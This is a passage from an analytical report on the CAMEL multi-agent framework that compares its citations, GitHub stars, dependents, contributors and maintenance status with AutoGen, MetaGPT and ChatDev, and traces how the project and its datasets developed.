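By December 2025, the description of CAMEL had shifted. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among "experimental or domain-specific" frameworks in one passage and groups it with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT in another. The paper describes CAMEL as a framework for exploring cooperation in large populations of agents, which fits CAMEL-AI's later interest in very large numbers of agents better than it fits the two-agent method of 2023.

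### Citation counts

Citation counts for CAMEL differ too much between websites to rank it against its rivals. Awesome LLM Papers, an online list of research papers, lists 66 citations for the CAMEL paper by Li and colleagues and 941 for *Generative Agents*, by Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023). The research site of UPDF, a maker of PDF software, lists 313 for the CAMEL paper. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent systems hosted at MIT, lists roughly 500 for MetaGPT. None of these figures is individually dated.

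Part of the disagreement over CAMEL's citation count may come from a change in its title. The preprint's title originally included "Large Scale Language Model Society", which later became "Large Language Model Society". The count of 313 belongs to the older title and the count of 66 to the newer one, so an index that treats them as separate papers would split the citations. *Generative Agents* is probably well ahead either way, since its count of 941 is about three times CAMEL's higher count.

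A better count would still mix very different kinds of citation. ChatDev cites CAMEL as a system it built on, MetaGPT cites it as one to improve on, and AutoGen cites it while arguing that CAMEL usually fails. The front page of the CAMEL repository suggests this sentence for researchers citing the software: "We use the CAMEL framework to develop the agents used in our experiments." Counting the papers that contain a sentence like that would measure use much better than the citation total does.

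### What developers build with

Wang and colleagues tried to measure use directly. They collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, keeping only those with more than 10 stars (users' bookmarks or marks of approval) and 5 forks (users' own copies of a project). They then counted the topic tags that developers attach to their projects and took the ten frameworks that appeared most often. The ten included CAMEL but not ChatDev.

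The table gives five of the ten. "Dependents" are other GitHub projects that declare the framework as something they need in order to run.

| Framework | Stars | Dependents | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 272,000 | 105 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 3,900 | 22 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 17,200 | 19 |
| CAMEL | 14,700 | 163 | 3 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 119 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that MetaGPT, BabyAGI and CAMEL are popular but little used, and suggest that MetaGPT serves mainly as a demonstration. The numbers of dependents support their conclusion, although CAMEL differs slightly from MetaGPT in having more dependents with a quarter of the stars. Both have far fewer dependents than AutoGen and especially LangChain.

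The last column is less reliable. The difference between three projects and two is negligible, and the tags seem to miss most use. Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most-starred quarter of their projects use two or more frameworks, which would mean at least 750 uses. The column adds up to 199 for all ten frameworks, so the two figures can't use the same measure.

The dates are also a problem. Wang and colleagues say they collected the figures up to July 2025, but Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 49,246 stars for AutoGen on 31 August, fewer than the 51,400 in the table. Popular projects rarely lose thousands of stars, so the table was probably compiled after that date. The study's text lists only 48,700 stars for MetaGPT, which must be an older count. These discrepancies don't change the star counts' order of magnitude.

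The count of 163 dependents includes software that declares CAMEL as a dependency, but not software that contains a copy of its code. ChatDev, the clearest known case of someone building on CAMEL, would therefore not be included.

Wang and colleagues studied developers' opinions of the frameworks by reading 11,910 discussion threads from projects named after the frameworks. CAMEL accounts for 249 threads, AutoGen for 988 and LangChain for 6,006. Some of the CAMEL threads may be about Apache Camel, an older, unrelated piece of software, because the search went by name. Developers found CAMEL good at simple interactions, but complained of abstract examples, a lack of practical tool integration, and a lot of manual coding for complex tasks. These opinions describe working with the software, and the study did not test the frameworks against each other on any task.

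About a fifth of the problems developers raised across agent projects concerned tasks that did not end properly, which also happened in CAMEL's early conversations. Some agents kept calling tools or each other until the software cut them off, and others kept exchanging messages after the work was finished. Framework designers had still not solved this problem more than two years after CAMEL's release.

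### Stars, forks and contributors

Ecosyste.ms, Star History and beam track the popularity of open-source projects. Ecosyste.ms has the earlier figures, and the *camel-ai/camel* pages on Star History and beam have more recent ones for CAMEL. Star History and beam also have similar pages for its rivals. The 2026 figures are rounded.

| Framework | Date | Stars | Forks | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
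| CAMEL | 14 May 2024 | 4,496 | 554 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| CAMEL | 7 May 2025 | 12,327 | 1,300 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| CAMEL | 15 April 2026 | 16,700 | 1,900 | 202 | Star History |
| CAMEL | 5 October 2026 | 18,000 | 2,100 | 238 | beam |
| AutoGen | 17 May 2024 | 25,963 | 3,734 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| AutoGen | 31 August 2025 | 49,246 | 7,521 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| AutoGen | 10 May 2026 | 57,800 | 8,700 | 533 | Star History |
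| AutoGen | 5 October 2026 | 61,000 | 9,200 | 534 | beam |
| MetaGPT | 5 May 2025 | 55,290 | 6,581 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| MetaGPT | 23 May 2026 | 68,000 | 8,700 | 148 | beam |
| ChatDev | about May 2024 | 23,236 | 2,906 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| ChatDev | 28 October 2026 | 34,600 | 4,300 | 19 | Star History |

CAMEL came first, but AutoGen became more popular. In May 2024, AutoGen's repository was nine months old and had almost six times as many stars as CAMEL's, which was fourteen months old. By October 2026, CAMEL's total had quadrupled, while AutoGen's had somewhat more than doubled. CAMEL gained about 7,800 stars in the year to May 2025 but fewer than 6,000 in the next seventeen months.

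ChatDev has nearly twice as many stars as CAMEL, although its developers built it partly from CAMEL's code. People star the project they come across, and those stars don't count toward the software it was built from. Publicity also strongly affects star counts. ChatDev reached first place on GitHub's daily list of trending projects several times in September and October 2023, and first place among Python projects in February 2026, shortly after a new release. Stars are therefore a fair measure of how many people noticed a project, but not of how much other developers took from it.

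The comparison is different for contributors, since contributing takes work. CAMEL has 238, more than MetaGPT, while ChatDev has just 19. The sites may count contributors differently, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between CAMEL and ChatDev is large. Outsiders have evidently found CAMEL's library worth working on, whatever they thought of it as a finished product.

Downloads would be a better measure of usage than stars. The beam site rates each project's package installations on a scale that appears to run to 1,000, but doesn't give the underlying numbers. It rated CAMEL 493 and AutoGen 993 in October 2026, and MetaGPT 491 in May.

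CAMEL-AI itself claims more than 200 contributors, more than 4,000 forks and 30,000 community members. The contributor figure agrees with the outside counts. The fork figure is about twice the number for the main repository, so it may include CAMEL-AI's other projects. An older CAMEL-AI page claimed only "1000+" members, and neither page defines membership.

The developers' own claims about the project have also become stronger. In May 2024, the short description on its GitHub page was the paper's title. By May 2025, it was "The first and the best multi-agent framework".

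### What the project became

The current CAMEL library does much more than run two agents in conversation. By August 2026, the front page of its repository listed modules for memory, document retrieval and benchmarks. It also listed modules for running code, using tools and involving people, which AutoGen's developers had found missing in 2023. The complaint about tools that Wang and colleagues found is about how practical they are, and a list of modules can't show that.

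The first example on that page is a single agent with a web search tool. Role-playing is still available, but it is now one of several ways to organise agents. Another, Workforce, has a team of agents work together, for instance as a panel of judges for a programming competition.

CAMEL-AI has also started separate projects, including OWL, a general-purpose agent system, and OASIS, a social simulator. The front page advertises simulations of up to a million agents, but this figure measures capacity and doesn't show whether the agents behave like real people. OASIS resembles Generative Agents more than it does CAMEL's stock trader and programmer, because its agents form a society and have no single task to finish.

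Li's company, Eigent, has extended the work commercially with a desktop application of the same name. In an early version of the front page, Li and colleagues wrote that they intended CAMEL "solely for research use". The suggested uses on the current page include managing Airbnb listings and Cloudflare's internet services. The code's Apache licence has always allowed such uses.

Li and colleagues released the datasets under a stricter licence that forbids commercial use, and advised people to use any model trained on them only for research. They published the conversations on Hugging Face, along with the problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Other teams could use the data without using the library, as ChatDev's developers did for their test tasks. CAMEL's counts of stars, forks and dependents do not include this kind of reuse.

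Besides the agents modelled on BabyAGI, CAMEL's developers credit others for two methods of producing training data. Self-Instruct, by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, has a language model generate the instructions it will later learn from. PersonaHub, by Tao Ge and colleagues, uses a large collection of invented personas to make the generated data more varied. CAMEL's original datasets were also meant to be varied, but they used 50 roles on each side, compared with the billion personas mentioned in the PersonaHub paper's title.

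The front page also has a list of work "built with CAMEL", which contains ChatDev, Eigent and two tools that turn scientific papers into posters and videos, but not AutoGen or MetaGPT. CAMEL-AI has good reason to claim influence on well-known frameworks, but of these three it lists only ChatDev, the one whose developers acknowledged that influence.

### Which frameworks are still maintained

CAMEL has stayed active longer than most of its early rivals. On 5 October 2026, the site beam rated CAMEL "stable" and listed its latest code change as 15 days old. The site rates AutoGen and MetaGPT as "dying".

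In May 2026, beam reported that MetaGPT had last been changed on 21 January. AutoGen declined because of a decision by Microsoft. When the company released a preview of its new Agent Framework, it said that AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. A later notice on the front page of Wu and colleagues' AutoGen describes it as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Agent Framework. By October, nobody had changed AutoGen's code for six months.

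AutoGen nevertheless had a much higher installation score that month. Developers keep using software they have built into their products long after its makers have moved on. AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, had 14,700 stars and 342 contributors on 22 November, according to Star History, which put it still behind CAMEL in stars but already ahead in contributors.

ChatDev's developers have rebuilt their system. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* describes the version released on 7 January 2026 as a platform where users set up teams of agents without writing code, for tasks from charts to 3D models. Users can still run the original software company as one ready-made workflow. The developers have moved the old program to a separate branch of the repository for maintenance, and their outline of the new code doesn't mention a `camel` folder.
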